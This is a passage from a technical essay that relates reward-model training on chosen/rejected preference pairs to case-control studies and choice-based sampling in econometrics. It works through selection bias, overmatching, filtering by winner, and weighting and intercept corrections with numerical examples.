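The lost intercept matters when researchers want an absolute risk. Sampling by outcome distorts how common the outcome is, so they need more information, such as known sampling rates that they can turn into weights (*A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis*, 2026). The slopes are independent of the ratio of cases to controls only if the logistic model is correct (*Sequential Testing for Assessing the Incremental Value of Biomarkers*, 2025). If the model is just an approximation, a different ratio gives different slopes. Preference pairs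 impose a one-to-one ratio however many answers are good, which could affect a reward model too simple to represent the true reward.

The derivation also treated $s_1$ and $s_0$ as plain numbers. If the chance of recruitment varies with a person's features, the log-odds among the recruits become

$$a + b\cdot z + \log\frac{s_1(z)}{s_0(z)}$$

and the regression can't tell the last term from a real effect. Within each outcome, then, selection must not depend on the features under study. (Strictly, it may depend on them if it does so in the same proportion for cases and controls, because the ratio is then constant.) The result of Prentice and Pyke rests on this premise, and mixed-source pairs can violate it.

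### One case, one control, one prompt

Researchers often match each case with a control who shares some background, such as a family or a village. That background may affect the risk of disease, so each pair $i$ gets its own intercept $a_i$. Let $z_1$ be the features of the case and $z_0$ those of the control. Given that exactly one of the two people is ill, the probability that it is the one with features $z_1$ is

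$$\frac{e^{a_i + b\cdot z_1}}{e^{a_i + b\cdot z_1} + e^{a_i + b\cdot z_0}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b\cdot(z_1 - z_0)}} = \sigma\big(b\cdot(z_1 - z_0)\big)$$

The intercept $a_i$ cancels, along with everything the two people share. The manual for *The LOGISTIC Procedure* in SAS, a standard statistics program, gives the likelihood for matched data as the product of these probabilities over all pairs. Fitting the model maximises this likelihood.

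If we take the negative logarithm of this expression and replace $b\cdot z$ with $r(x,y)$, we get the Bradley-Terry loss. The chosen response is the case, the rejected response is the control, and the prompt is the matching variable. The only difference is that a reward model computes its score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of listed features.

*Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software* (Tennenbaum and Kapelner, 2026) traces the idea behind this likelihood to Penrose, who in 1934 compared siblings to isolate the effect of parental age on Down syndrome. In the 1970s, McFadden developed it for economics, to model how people choose among alternatives, and Prentice and Breslow developed it for matched medical studies.

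Cancelling the intercepts is better than estimating them. Breslow and Day, in a standard textbook on case-control studies, show that for a single yes-or-no exposure, fitting a separate intercept to every pair gives the square of the correct odds ratio. The correct estimate is the number of pairs in which only the case has the exposure, divided by the number in which only the control has it. In the earlier example, the chosen source puts lists in 60 per cent of its texts and the rejected source does so in 30 per cent. Only the chosen text has a list in 42 per cent of pairs, and only the rejected text has one in 12 per cent, so the correct estimate is 42/12, or 3.5. Fitted intercepts would give 12.25. The other 46 per cent of pairs, in which both texts or neither have a list, do not affect the correct estimate.

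Matching also usually prevents researchers from estimating the effect of the variable they matched on. Preference pairs are matched on the prompt, so the reward contains a free term $c(x)$ that the data can't determine. A reward model trained on these pairs can rank two answers to the same prompt, but the data can't show whether a good recipe should get a higher reward than a good condolence letter.

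### The study base

The premise about selection is hard to check directly because researchers rarely know the sampling rates for every kind of person. *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. I. Principles* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) gives a more practical rule, the study-base principle. It requires cases and controls to represent the same base, meaning the population whose members would enter the study as cases if they fell ill. Researchers can therefore ask of each control whether they would have enrolled that person as a case if the person had developed the disease.

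*Local Central Limit Theorems, the High-Order Correlations of Rejective Sampling* (Arratia, Goldstein and Langholz, 2005) uses as an example a study of blood-pressure drugs that passes this test. The cases were 623 members of a health plan in Washington State who were on such drugs and had suffered a heart attack. The controls were other members on such drugs, grouped by sex, age and calendar year. Any control who had a heart attack would have become a case. The risk was 60 per cent higher for users of calcium channel blockers than for users of two alternatives, and doctors changed their treatment as a result.

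The opium study shows how the choice of controls can change a result. In its pilot phase, researchers compared 130 cancer patients with 260 hospital patients instead of neighbours. They chose hospital patients whose illnesses seemed unrelated to tobacco, alcohol or diet, many of them from trauma wards. These criteria did not cover opium, and 28 per cent of the hospital controls had used it, against 18 per cent of the neighbours in the main phase. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio for opium was 1.09 with hospital controls and 1.77 with neighbours. Only the estimate with neighbours was statistically distinguishable from 1.

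The gap between the two estimates might be partly due to chance, since a direct test of the difference was not significant for opium use overall. But it was significant for long-term use, and a large cohort from the same region suggested that the neighbours were the more representative group. A rough calculation that ignores the matching gives an odds ratio of 1.4 for the pilot's patients compared with its own controls, and 2.3 for the same patients compared with the neighbours.

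The two phases gave similar results for tobacco because hospital patients and neighbours used it at similar rates. A poor control group thus distorts estimates only for features on which it differs from the base. Such a difference can arise when controls are in hospital because of a disease that the exposure causes or prevents (Wacholder, Chatterjee and Hartge, 2002, *Joint Effect of Genes and Environment Distorted by Selection Biases*).

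For preference data, the test is whether the builder would have put a rejected text in the chosen column if it had been a good answer. Labels based on source fail this test because even the weak model's best text goes into the rejected column. The weak model's texts are therefore outside the base that the chosen texts come from.

Filters can also violate the principle. Wacholder and colleagues accept an exclusion rule that applies equally to cases and controls, since it only narrows the base. They object to a rule that applies to only one group, such as excluding controls who have moved house while keeping cases who have. A dataset builder who deletes refusals only from the rejected column makes the same mistake. Refusals then appear only among the chosen responses, so the reward for refusing goes up.

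### The bias in mixed-source pairs

Labels can be entirely accurate and still produce this bias. Imagine a builder who has raters mark every answer as good or bad, then keeps the good answers of source $A$ as chosen and the bad answers of source $B$ as rejected. For a given prompt, let $A(y)$ and $B(y)$ be the probabilities that each source writes text $y$, and let $g(y)$ be the chance that a rater calls $y$ good. If $A$'s answers are good a fraction $G_A$ of the time and $B$'s a fraction $G_B$, the two columns have the distributions

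$$p_+(y) = \frac{A(y)\,g(y)}{G_A}, \qquad p_-(y) = \frac{B(y)\,\big(1-g(y)\big)}{1-G_B}$$

If the builder pairs texts from the two columns at random for each prompt, the best-fitting reward is the logarithm of $p_+/p_-$, as Pukdee and colleagues proved. Therefore

$$r(y) = \log\frac{g(y)}{1-g(y)} + \log\frac{A(y)}{B(y)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}$$

The first term is what the builder wants, the log-odds that the answer is good. The second is the selection term $\log(s_1/s_0)$ again, now varying with the text. It measures how much more readily a text enters the chosen column than the rejected one for reasons other than the raters' verdict. The design of the dataset decides which terms are present:

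| Chosen texts | Rejected texts | Reward, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers of $A$ | Bad answers of $A$ | $\log\frac{g}{1-g}$ |
| Good answers of $A$ | Bad answers of $B$ | $\log\frac{g}{1-g} + \log\frac{A}{B}$ |
| All answers of $A$ | All answers of $B$ | $\log\frac{A}{B}$ |

Now let $A$ use lists in 60 per cent of its answers and $B$ in 30 per cent, and suppose lists have nothing to do with quality. $A$'s good answers then have lists as often as its bad ones, and the same is true of $B$'s. In 1,000 pairs, the counts are:

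| | With a list | Without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen (good answers of $A$) | 600 | 400 |
| Rejected (bad answers of $B$) | 300 | 700 |

The apparent odds ratio is (600 × 700)/(400 × 300), or 3.5, although the true one is 1. A list adds 1.25 to the reward, all of it from the second term. Pure source labels give the same figure. Checking the labels more carefully would not reduce it, because every chosen answer here is already good and every rejected one is bad.

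The bias can also hide a real merit, as the hospital controls hid the apparent effect of opium. Suppose that admitting uncertainty doubles the odds that an answer is good, but the odds that an answer contains such an admission are twice as high for $B$ as for $A$. The two factors cancel, the apparent odds ratio is 1, and admitting uncertainty neither raises nor lowers the reward, even though the builder would want to encourage it.

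Judged pairs are closer to a cohort study. The builder takes one text from each source before anyone knows which will win, and the judge then compares them. The chance of drawing any two texts therefore doesn't depend on which one the judge later prefers. The source probabilities multiply the probabilities of both outcomes equally and cancel, so the term $\log(A/B)$ disappears as long as the judge responds only to the text.

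Confounding can remain. It occurs when a feature gets credit for the effect of something that accompanies it. In Huang and Goyal's judged pairs, for example, Gemma won more often than Mistral. If Gemma's better answers also had more lists, a reward model unable to detect what made them better would learn to score lists higher. Wacholder and colleagues note that researchers can adjust for a confounder once they have measured it. Likewise, a capable reward model with enough judged pairs can learn to separate lists from quality, because in some pairs a poor answer with a list loses.

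Wacholder and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment for selection bias. If researchers can identify the factor that influenced selection, they can treat it as a confounder. For mixed-source pairs, that factor is the source. But if $A$ supplies every chosen text and $B$ every rejected one, the source predicts the label perfectly, leaving no variation in the label for other features to explain. The adjustment therefore works only if each source supplies both chosen and rejected texts.

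### Where the comparison fails

The hospital where a patient is recruited doesn't cause their cancer, so an epidemiologist can treat differences between recruiting sites as a nuisance. In preference data, the source does affect quality. A strong model writes better answers, which is why the dataset's builder picked it. When the labels depend only on the source, $\log(A/B)$ contains all the information about quality as well as all the bias, so removing it would leave nothing to learn.

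When the raters' verdicts also affect which responses are chosen, the reward counts some merits twice. If showing the working doubles the odds that an answer is good, and the odds that an answer shows its working are 1.5 times as high for $A$ as for $B$, the apparent odds ratio is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. Exaggerating a real merit in this way probably does less harm than rewarding an irrelevant habit.

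Disease is also more clearly defined than quality. Pathologists confirmed every cancer in the Golestan study from a tissue sample, whereas Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their own crowdworkers about which answer was better. The function $g$ therefore depends on who the raters are, and a reward that recovers $g$ perfectly includes their tastes and mistakes.

Whether a response is "chosen" depends on the other response in the pair, so a mediocre answer can be chosen in one pair and rejected in another. A cancer diagnosis doesn't depend on the control in this way. A matched medical study may also contain pairs of two ill people or two healthy ones. Tennenbaum and Kapelner explain that such pairs drop out of the usual likelihood, though their method recovers some information from them about the other features. In a preference dataset without ties, a pair of equally good answers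 still gets a label and therefore affects the fit.

Texts also have far more features than a medical questionnaire can cover. Shakeri and colleagues adjusted their opium estimates for education, ethnicity, place of residence and three forms of tobacco. Nobody can write a comparable list for a text, because punctuation, favourite adverbs and the length of the second paragraph might all differ between sources. With enough features, some combination of them will perfectly separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Fokianos (2008), in *Comparing two samples by penalized logistic regression*, notes that no best-fitting slopes exist in that case, because larger ones always improve the fit. A penalty on large slopes restores a unique answer, but it doesn't distinguish features that reflect quality from those that reflect the source.

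*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies. III. Design Options* (Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues, 1992) describes a widespread worry that patients recall their past differently from healthy people, for example because they search their memories for a cause or deny any responsibility. Preference pairs avoid this problem because the data are the responses themselves rather than memories, and a reward model processes both responses in the same way.

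### Overmatching

A dataset builder worried about lists or length might match on more than the prompt, for example by pairing each chosen text only with a rejected text of similar length. This can introduce bias or waste data, and Wacholder and colleagues call matching that does either "overmatching".

Their example of bias concerns oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. In one study that IARC's textbook describes, 39 per cent of cases and 20 per cent of controls had taken oestrogens, an odds ratio of about 2.6. Oestrogen also strongly influences hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining that can develop into cancer. If researchers match cases and controls on hyperplasia, they remove the part of oestrogen's effect that works through it and so underestimate the drug's risk.

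The answer about bread dough that explains the gluten is better partly because it covers more of the question. Suppose a dataset builder tries to discourage padding by matching chosen and rejected answers on the number of points they make. An answer that explains both yeast and gluten is then compared only with answers that make as many points, so the data no longer reflect the advantage of covering more. The reward learned from these pairs undervalues completeness, because the matching variable was part of what made the answer good.

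Matching can also waste data without causing bias. Wacholder and colleagues give the example of yellow fingers, which are associated with smoking but don't themselves affect the risk of lung cancer. Matching on them leaves the estimate of smoking's effect unbiased but makes it less precise, because most people with yellow fingers smoke, so matched cases and controls seldom differ in smoking.

If readers don't care about length, but length accompanies something they do care about, it behaves like yellow fingers. Suppose half of all answers are long, and that 90 per cent of the long ones and 10 per cent of the short ones explain the gluten. Half the time, two answers picked at random will differ in whether they explain it. Two answers of the same length will differ only 18 per cent of the time, so a builder who matches answers on length would need nearly three times as many pairs to get the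 same number of useful comparisons.

Overmatching can't be corrected in the analysis, because the missing comparisons were never collected. Wacholder and colleagues therefore advise matching only on factors that researchers need to control for but don't want to study. Response length may be such a factor when the prompt asks for the capital of Peru, but not when it asks for a full explanation. A dataset builder who matches every pair on length will therefore overmatch some of them.

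## Choice-based sampling and its corrections

Economists faced the same sampling problem when they studied how people travel to work. Their results show which ways of collecting preference pairs do not bias the learned reward, and provide corrections for some that do.

### Sampling people by trait or by choice

Suppose a planner wants to know how fares, travel times and income affect whether commuters take public transport or drive. Visiting a random sample of homes is expensive. *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples* (Manski and Lerman, 1977) considers the cheaper plan of interviewing public transport users at the station and drivers at the car park. Manski and Lerman call this choice-based sampling because the planner finds people through the choices they made.

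Exogenous sampling instead selects people by traits that come before the choice, such as age. If the planner interviews twice as many pensioners as their share of the population warrants, the pensioners in the sample still take the bus as often as other pensioners in the city. A correct model that includes age therefore still gives the right answer. But everyone the planner meets at a bus stop takes the bus, so a sample collected there exaggerates how popular buses are at every age.

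Bierlaire, in *Sampling*, a set of lecture slides, puts numbers on the difference. A million employees can stay in their pension plan or switch to another. Of the 400,000 who would pay no penalty for switching, 100,000 switch. Of the 600,000 who would pay one, 90,000 do. A logit model, the economists' name for logistic regression, describes the log-odds of switching with a constant and an effect of the penalty:

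| Who is in the sample | Constant | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.10 | −0.64 |
| 1 in 1,600 of those without a penalty, 1 in 800 of those with one | −1.10 | −0.64 |
| 1 in 1,190 of those who stay, 1 in 595 of those who switch | −0.41 | −0.64 |

Sampling by penalty changes neither estimate, but sampling by choice adds log 2 (0.69) to the constant because switchers enter the sample at twice the rate of stayers. The same intercept shift occurs in case-control studies. The model then predicts that 40 per cent of penalty-free employees switch, when 25 per cent do.

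Exogenous sampling is harmless only if the model includes the trait used to select the sample. Bierlaire warns that a model with only a constant reproduces the sample's switching rate, which is 17.5 per cent in the second row of the table, rather than the population's rate of 19 per cent.

Choice-based sampling does not bias the estimated effect of the penalty, because the model is a logit with a constant for each option. Other models can give biased estimates, as Bierlaire shows with simulated Swiss travellers who choose between a car, an ordinary train and a planned high-speed train. The true model is a nested logit, in which some options are closer substitutes than others. Ordinary-train passengers made up 13 per cent of the population but 60 per cent of each sample. Ordinary estimation put the effect of travel time on the high-speed train at −0.0042 on average, about half the true value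 of −0.0081, while a method that modelled the sampling gave −0.0080. Two earlier papers, one with Bierlaire as an author, had claimed that ordinary estimation would work for such models.

### Why fairly judged pairs recover the reward

In a preference dataset, the judge corresponds to the commuter, the two responses to the bus and the car, and the label to the choice. If the builder takes one response from source $A$ and one from source $B$, the sampling is exogenous because both options are fixed before the judge sees them, even if the sources are very unequal. The sampling becomes choice-based if the builder later drops pairs according to which source won.

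Suppose that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward $u$ and pays no attention to who wrote what. Take any two texts, $a$ and $b$, that answer the same prompt. They meet in a pair if $A$ writes $a$ and $B$ writes $b$, or the other way round, so the frequency of the comparison is $m = A(a)B(b) + A(b)B(a)$. The judge prefers $a$ in a fraction $\sigma(u(a)-u(b))$ of these comparisons. The odds that $a$ is the chosen text are therefore

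$$\frac{m\,\sigma\big(u(a)-u(b)\big)}{m\,\sigma\big(u(b)-u(a)\big)} = e^{\,u(a)-u(b)}$$

The sources appear only in $m$, which cancels. The reward with the lowest loss is $u$, up to a constant for each prompt. Pukdee and colleagues prove more generally that if some Bradley-Terry reward describes the preferences in a dataset, a reward that minimises the loss reproduces them for almost every pair of texts the dataset compares.

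The lists from the earlier examples illustrate the cancellation. Suppose $A$ uses a list in 60 per cent of its texts, $B$ uses one in 30 per cent, and the judge has no preference between any of these texts. In 1,000 pairs, only $A$'s text has a list in 420, and only $B$'s has one in 120. The judge splits both groups evenly, so lists win 210 + 60 = 270 times and lose 270 times. The odds ratio is 1, which is correct for a judge with no preference, whereas source labels give 3.5.

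The result covers only texts that the dataset compares. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes this point about both Bradley-Terry rewards and DPO, and traces them to the logit models McFadden developed for consumer choice. If neither source ever answers in one sentence, a fair judge's labels can't show whether readers would have preferred a one-sentence answer. A reward model will still score such an answer, but only by extrapolating.

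### Where the cancellation fails

A reward model that can't represent $u$ loses the protection. Suppose $A$'s answers are better in some way unrelated to lists, so that $A$ wins 70 per cent of every kind of pair. Lists then win 330 times and lose 210, and a model that could detect only lists would add 0.45 to the reward of any text with a list. If the same judge compared pairs from a single source whose lists were unrelated to quality, that model would add nothing.

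Even a reward model with unlimited capacity can't represent some preferences, because no set of scores fits them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, with three people who each rank three answers consistently. A randomly chosen person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each with probability 2/3. Scores can't form a cycle, so any Bradley-Terry reward can only approximate these preferences.

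Munos and colleagues prove that such a compromise depends on which responses the dataset contains. When both texts in a pair come from the same pool, the best-fitting reward gives each answer the correct average win rate against the pool, though not against each rival. If the three answers are equally common, each wins half the time and all get the same reward. Suppose instead that $y_3$ makes up half the pool and the other two a quarter each, with preferences unchanged. The win rate of $y_2$, which usually beats $y_3$, rises to 54 per cent, and that of $y_1$ falls to 46 per cent. The fitted reward then ranks $y_2$ first and predicts that it beats $y_1$ 58 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 33 per cent. A source that produces many answers of one kind can therefore raise the reward of answers that usually beat that kind.

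Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward with a model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. The model's target for a pair doesn't depend on how often that pair occurs. A model with limited capacity would still fit some pairs well at the expense of others, so the proposal handles circular preferences better than it handles limited capacity.

The cancellation also assumes plenty of data, and $B$ may hardly ever win. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, study outcomes such as wars, which occurred in 1,042 of 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries. They show that logistic regression underestimates the probability of a rare outcome. In a simple case where only the constant is unknown, the bias in the constant is roughly

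$$\frac{\bar p - 0.5}{n\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $\bar p$ is the share with the rare outcome. For 500 judged pairs of which $B$ wins 10, the formula gives −0.05. The standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.32, so random error is the greater worry in this example. Nearly everything the dataset can teach about when $B$'s text is better comes from ten pairs, and if six of those ten texts happen to open with a question, a flexible reward model may give the question some of the credit.

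A judge who favours one source breaks the cancellation more directly. If the judge adds a bonus $\delta$ to everything $A$ writes, $a$ beats $b$ with probability $\sigma(u(a)-u(b)+\delta)$. With $\delta = 0.5$, $A$'s text wins 62 per cent of the comparisons between equally good answers. If a reader can tell from the text alone who wrote it, the best-fitting reward is $u$, with $\delta$ added for every text by $A$. More pairs from the same judge won't help, because the labels would be identical if all of $A$'s texts really were better by $\delta$. Language-model judges that prefer text resembling their own are an example.

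### Filtering pairs by the winner

Fair labels can also go wrong after the judging. Imagine a builder who expects $A$ to win and regards $B$'s wins as probable mistakes. The builder keeps every pair that $A$ wins and only a fraction $k$ of the pairs that $B$ wins. For a text $a$ by $A$ and a text $b$ by $B$, the log-odds among the kept pairs are

$$\log\frac{P(a \text{ chosen} \mid \text{kept})}{P(b \text{ chosen} \mid \text{kept})} = u(a) - u(b) + \log\frac{1}{k}$$

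If the source can be identified from the text, a reward model can fit these log-odds exactly by adding $\log(1/k)$ to the reward of every text by $A$. With $k = 0.1$, this adds 2.30. The filter therefore has the same effect on the reward as a judge who gives $A$ a bonus of 2.30.

Suppose $A$ wins 700 of 1,000 pairs, the same share as Gemma in Huang and Goyal's judged dataset. The filter leaves 700 wins for $A$ and 30 for $B$, which raises $A$'s share from 70 to 96 per cent. When $B$'s text is better by 1, the judge prefers it 73 per cent of the time, but $A$'s text is chosen in 79 per cent of such pairs that the filter keeps. The learned reward is higher for $B$'s text only where the judge would have favoured it by more than ten to one.

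DPO amplifies the error as it does any other difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, its optimal policy multiplies the odds of writing like $A$ rather than like $B$ by an extra factor of $10^{10}$, although real training would stop far short of that.

A single feature usually reveals the source only in part, and it then picks up part of the shift. The next table returns to the judge with no preference between any of the texts, and to a reward model that detects only lists:

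| Fraction of $B$'s wins kept | Pairs left of 1,000 | Lists win : lists lose | Odds ratio | Added to the reward for a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 270 : 270 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 240 : 165 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 550 | 216 : 81 | 2.67 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 500 | 210 : 60 | 3.50 | 1.25 |

Once all of $B$'s wins are removed, the credit for a list is the same as under pure source labels, even though a fair judge compared every pair. A builder could easily remove them by accident. Argilla's relabelling of orca_dpo_pairs reversed about 2,000 labels, and deleting those pairs as errors, instead of swapping their labels, would set $k$ to zero.

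Counting each surviving win for $B$ as $1/k$ wins corrects the bias. At $k = 0.1$, the 30 surviving wins count as 300, which restores the balance of 700 to 300. In the table, the lists' 216 wins include 210 in pairs that $A$ won and 6 in pairs that $B$ won, so the weighted total is 210 + 60 = 270. Their 81 losses include 60 in pairs that $A$ won and 21 in pairs that $B$ won, so the weighted total is also 60 + 210 = 270, and the odds ratio returns to 1.

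At $k = 0$, weighting cannot correct the bias because the dataset no longer has overlap, the condition that each source supplies both chosen and rejected responses. If the text reveals the source, no finite reward fits best, as with any feature that perfectly separates chosen from rejected responses.

*Regression and other stories* (2026) reports regressions that use poll data to predict support for the Republican candidate in four US presidential elections. The coefficient for Black respondents lies between −1.0 and −3.5 in the polls of 1960, 1968 and 1972, but in 1964 it is −16.83, with a standard error of 420.40. Estimates like this arise when nobody in a group gives one of the two answers, so the coefficient diverges toward infinity and the software stops at some large number.

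Filters that ignore the winner are much safer. A builder can drop every pair whose texts differ greatly in length, or every pair about cookery, without changing the odds for the remaining pairs. Filters based on agreement between judges fall in between. Suppose three independent judges, all following the same $u$, vote on each pair, and the builder keeps only pairs with a unanimous vote. If each judge prefers $a$ with probability $p$, all three choose $a$ with probability $p^3$ and $b$ with probability $(1-p)^3$. This cubes the odds, so every difference in reward triples. The ranking of the texts is still correct, but DPO on these pairs has the same optimum as DPO on the unfiltered pairs with $\beta$ divided by three.

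### Weighting by population shares

The weight $1/k$ is a special case of Manski and Lerman's estimator, which divides each outcome's share of the population by its share of the sample. In the notation of King and Zeng, $\tau$ is the population share of an outcome and $\bar y$ is its sample share. The weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{\tau}{\bar y}, \qquad w_0 = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\bar y}$$

for observations with and without the outcome. The researcher multiplies each observation's contribution to the loss by its weight and fits the model as usual.

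In the filtering example, $B$ won 30 per cent of the original pairs and 4.1 per cent of the kept ones, so its wins get a weight of 0.30/0.041, or 7.3. $A$'s wins get a weight of 0.70/0.959, or 0.73. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and it is 10, or $1/k$.

The method requires the population shares. Imbens (1992), in *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models*, notes that Manski and Lerman considered only cases where researchers know these shares. The builder of a preference dataset knows $k$ because they chose it, but someone who downloads the dataset may know only that it is "filtered", and can't compute the weights without an estimate of how often each source won before filtering.

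Weighting removes the bias but increases the variance. In the list example with $k = 0.1$, the standard error of the estimated effect of a list is 0.20, compared with 0.09 if the builder had kept every pair. Reaching 0.09 with filtered data would require starting with 5.5 times as many judged pairs. For a judge with no preference, this factor is $(1+k)/(2k)$, so it is about 50 at $k = 0.01$. It grows without limit as $k$ approaches zero, which gives early warning of the loss of overlap. Large weights also magnify mistakes, since one mislabelled win for $B$ counts as ten at $k = 0.1$.

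Economists usually sample by choice to get enough observations of an outcome that a random sample might miss, as Hosek (1979) explains in *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data*. King and Zeng recommend collecting data on every war but only a small random share of the peaceful country pairs, because each observation of the rare outcome adds more information. Likewise, a builder who must shrink a preference dataset should discard pairs that the stronger source won. If $A$ has won 700 pairs and $B$ 300, the standard error of the log-odds that $A$ wins is 0.07. Discarding 400 of $A$'s wins at random raises it only to 0.08, while discarding 270 of $B$'s raises it to 0.19. In both cases, the remaining pairs need weights to correct for the discarded ones.

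### Correcting the intercept

King and Zeng describe an alternative that leaves the observations unweighted. The researcher fits an ordinary logistic regression and then subtracts from its constant

$$\log\left[\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\bar y}{1-\bar y}\right]$$

If the outcome is a win for $A$, the correction in the filtering example is $\log\left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{700}{30}\right) = \log 10$, or 2.30. A regression with only a constant would estimate 3.15 from the kept pairs. Subtracting 2.30 leaves 0.85, the logarithm of 700/300, which is $A$'s real advantage.

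An ordinary reward model has no constant from which to subtract this correction, because constants cancel in the difference between two rewards. A travel model can have separate constants for the bus and the car because they are the same two options in every choice. The responses in a preference pair change from one pair to the next, so a reward model can have separate constants only if it includes each response's source.

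A builder can include the source by changing the prediction for mixed-source pairs to

$$P(a \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) + \gamma\big)$$

where $a$ is the text by $A$ and $\gamma$ is a constant for the source. In same-source pairs $\gamma$ cancels. If the builder knows $k$, the best course is to fix $\gamma$ at $\log(1/k)$ during training and leave it out when using the reward model. The constant then accounts for the filter, and $r$ can learn $u$.

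Estimating $\gamma$ from the pairs doesn't work as well. If the text reveals the source, the builder could raise $\gamma$ by 1 and lower the reward of all of $A$'s texts by 1 without changing any prediction, so the data can't determine how much of $A$'s lead comes from the filter. If the model is too simple to detect the source, $\gamma$ has a definite value, but that value also includes real differences in quality. In the example, the estimate could be as high as 3.15, of which only 2.30 comes from the filter. Removing all of it would also remove $A$'s credit for better answers.

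King and Zeng report that correcting the intercept by a fixed constant is somewhat more precise than weighting when the model is correct, but that weighting can do better when the sample is large and the model is wrong. *Mediation analysis with case-control sampling* (2022) reports much the same result. With correct weights, a limited reward model approaches the fit it would have learned from all the judged pairs, while a fixed constant can lead to a different fit. With either method, the result still depends on which pairs the builder drew.

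No reward model is exactly correct, which favours weights as long as $k$ is not too small. King and Zeng prefer weights in most cases where researchers know the population shares, but warn that the usual formula for standard errors is badly wrong for weighted data. In the list example the choice hardly matters, because both methods give a standard error of 0.20 and neither can recover the information that the filter discarded.

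Econometricians have developed other estimators. *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples* (Cosslett, 1981), for example, maximises a "pseudo-likelihood" closely related to the likelihood for a random sample. King and Zeng show that several leading methods reduce to the intercept correction for a logit model, so a builder who uses the Bradley-Terry loss has little reason to adopt a more complicated method.

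### McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives

All these corrections assume that a judge compared the two texts. No judge compared the texts in source-labelled pairs, and the closest result in economics for such pairs concerns people who choose from a very large set. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden (1978) considers households choosing a home. A city has too many dwellings for a researcher to describe them all, so the researcher records the chosen home and a sample of the others. McFadden asks whether a logit model fitted to this small set $D$ gives the same estimates as one fitted to every dwelling in the city.

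It does if the model allows for how the researcher drew the set. Let $V_i$ be the value of home $i$ to the household, and let $s(D \mid i)$ be the probability of drawing the set $D$ when the household has chosen $i$. McFadden's corrected probability is

$$P(i \text{ chosen} \mid D) = \frac{e^{\,V_i + \log s(D \mid i)}}{\sum_{j \in D} e^{\,V_j + \log s(D \mid j)}}$$

If $s(D \mid i)$ is the same for every home in the set, the extra terms cancel and the ordinary logit is correct. McFadden calls this uniform conditioning. It holds when the researcher adds one other home completely at random, or fixes the set without regard to the household's choice. Dataset builders assemble judged pairs in the second way.

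The correction is easy to overlook. *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"* (2022) points out that a survey article from the previous year treated any subset of the true options as sufficient for estimation, and it derives the missing correction term.

The result applies to source-labelled pairs if we treat the strong model as the household. Writing an answer $y$ then counts as choosing it from all possible answers to the prompt, which happens with probability $p_+(y)$. In a logit model, the probability of choosing $y$ is proportional to $e^{v(y)}$, so $v(y) = \log p_+(y)$ up to a constant. This $v$ measures how likely the strong model is to write a text, which may differ from how much a judge would like it.

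The builder then draws the rejected text from another source with distribution $q$. If the strong model wrote $y_c$, the builder completes the pair by drawing $y_r$, which has probability $q(y_r)$. If the strong model had written $y_r$, the builder would have had to draw $y_c$, with probability $q(y_c)$. Putting these into McFadden's formula gives

$$P(y_c \text{ chosen} \mid D) = \sigma\Big(\big[v(y_c) - \log q(y_c)\big] - \big[v(y_r) - \log q(y_r)\big]\Big)$$

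An ordinary reward model omits the correction, so it learns $v - \log q$, which is the density ratio again. The economists' derivation also shows that the $-\log q$ term is an artefact of how the builder sampled the alternatives.

One change to the loss removes the artefact, and it is equivalent to Ma and Collins's correction for known noise. During training, the builder replaces $r(y)$ with $r(y) - \log q(y)$ for both texts. The fitted $r$ is then $v$, or $\log p_+$, and traits of the rejected source no longer affect the reward.

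However, a policy that generates each text with probability proportional to $e^{v}$ reproduces the chosen source exactly, with lists in 60 per cent of its texts and wrong answers in 30 per cent. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone targets the same distribution and needs neither rejected responses nor a correction. The reward still includes the chosen source's style, because nothing in the data distinguishes that style from the source's merits.

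The correction can still improve a ranking. In the earlier example, where list use and correctness are independent, the uncorrected reward scored a wrong answer with a list 0.41 above a correct answer without one. The strong model writes correct answers without lists 28 per cent of the time and wrong answers with lists 18 per cent of the time, so the corrected reward scores the correct answer 0.44 higher. But this order depends on how often the strong model uses lists. If it used them in 80 per cent of its texts, the figures would be 14 and 24 per cent, and the wrong answer would again score higher.

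McFadden also describes a shortcut for designs that take one home from each of several classes. The selection effect is then the same for every home in a class, so a constant for each class can absorb it. McFadden urges caution in interpreting these constants because they combine the selection effect with whatever households like about the class, and the source constant $\gamma$ has the same problem.

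McFadden's method also requires that the household could have chosen any option in the set, and that the researcher could have drawn the same set whichever of those options it chose. For source-labelled pairs, the weak model must therefore have some chance of writing the strong model's text. Many developers sample with a cut-off that excludes unlikely tokens at each step. A long answer from another model will almost certainly contain at least one excluded token, which makes $q(y_c)$ zero and its logarithm infinite. The builder could use the weak model's probabilities without the cut-off, but the rejected texts were not sampled from those probabilities.

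## Measuring how easily chosen and rejected responses can be told apart

The econometric corrections need sampling rates or model probabilities, which people who download a preference dataset rarely have. Measuring separability, or how accurately a simple classifier can tell chosen from rejected responses, requires only the texts. Separability will be high if source style predicts the labels, but it can also be high for legitimate reasons.

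### One feature at a time

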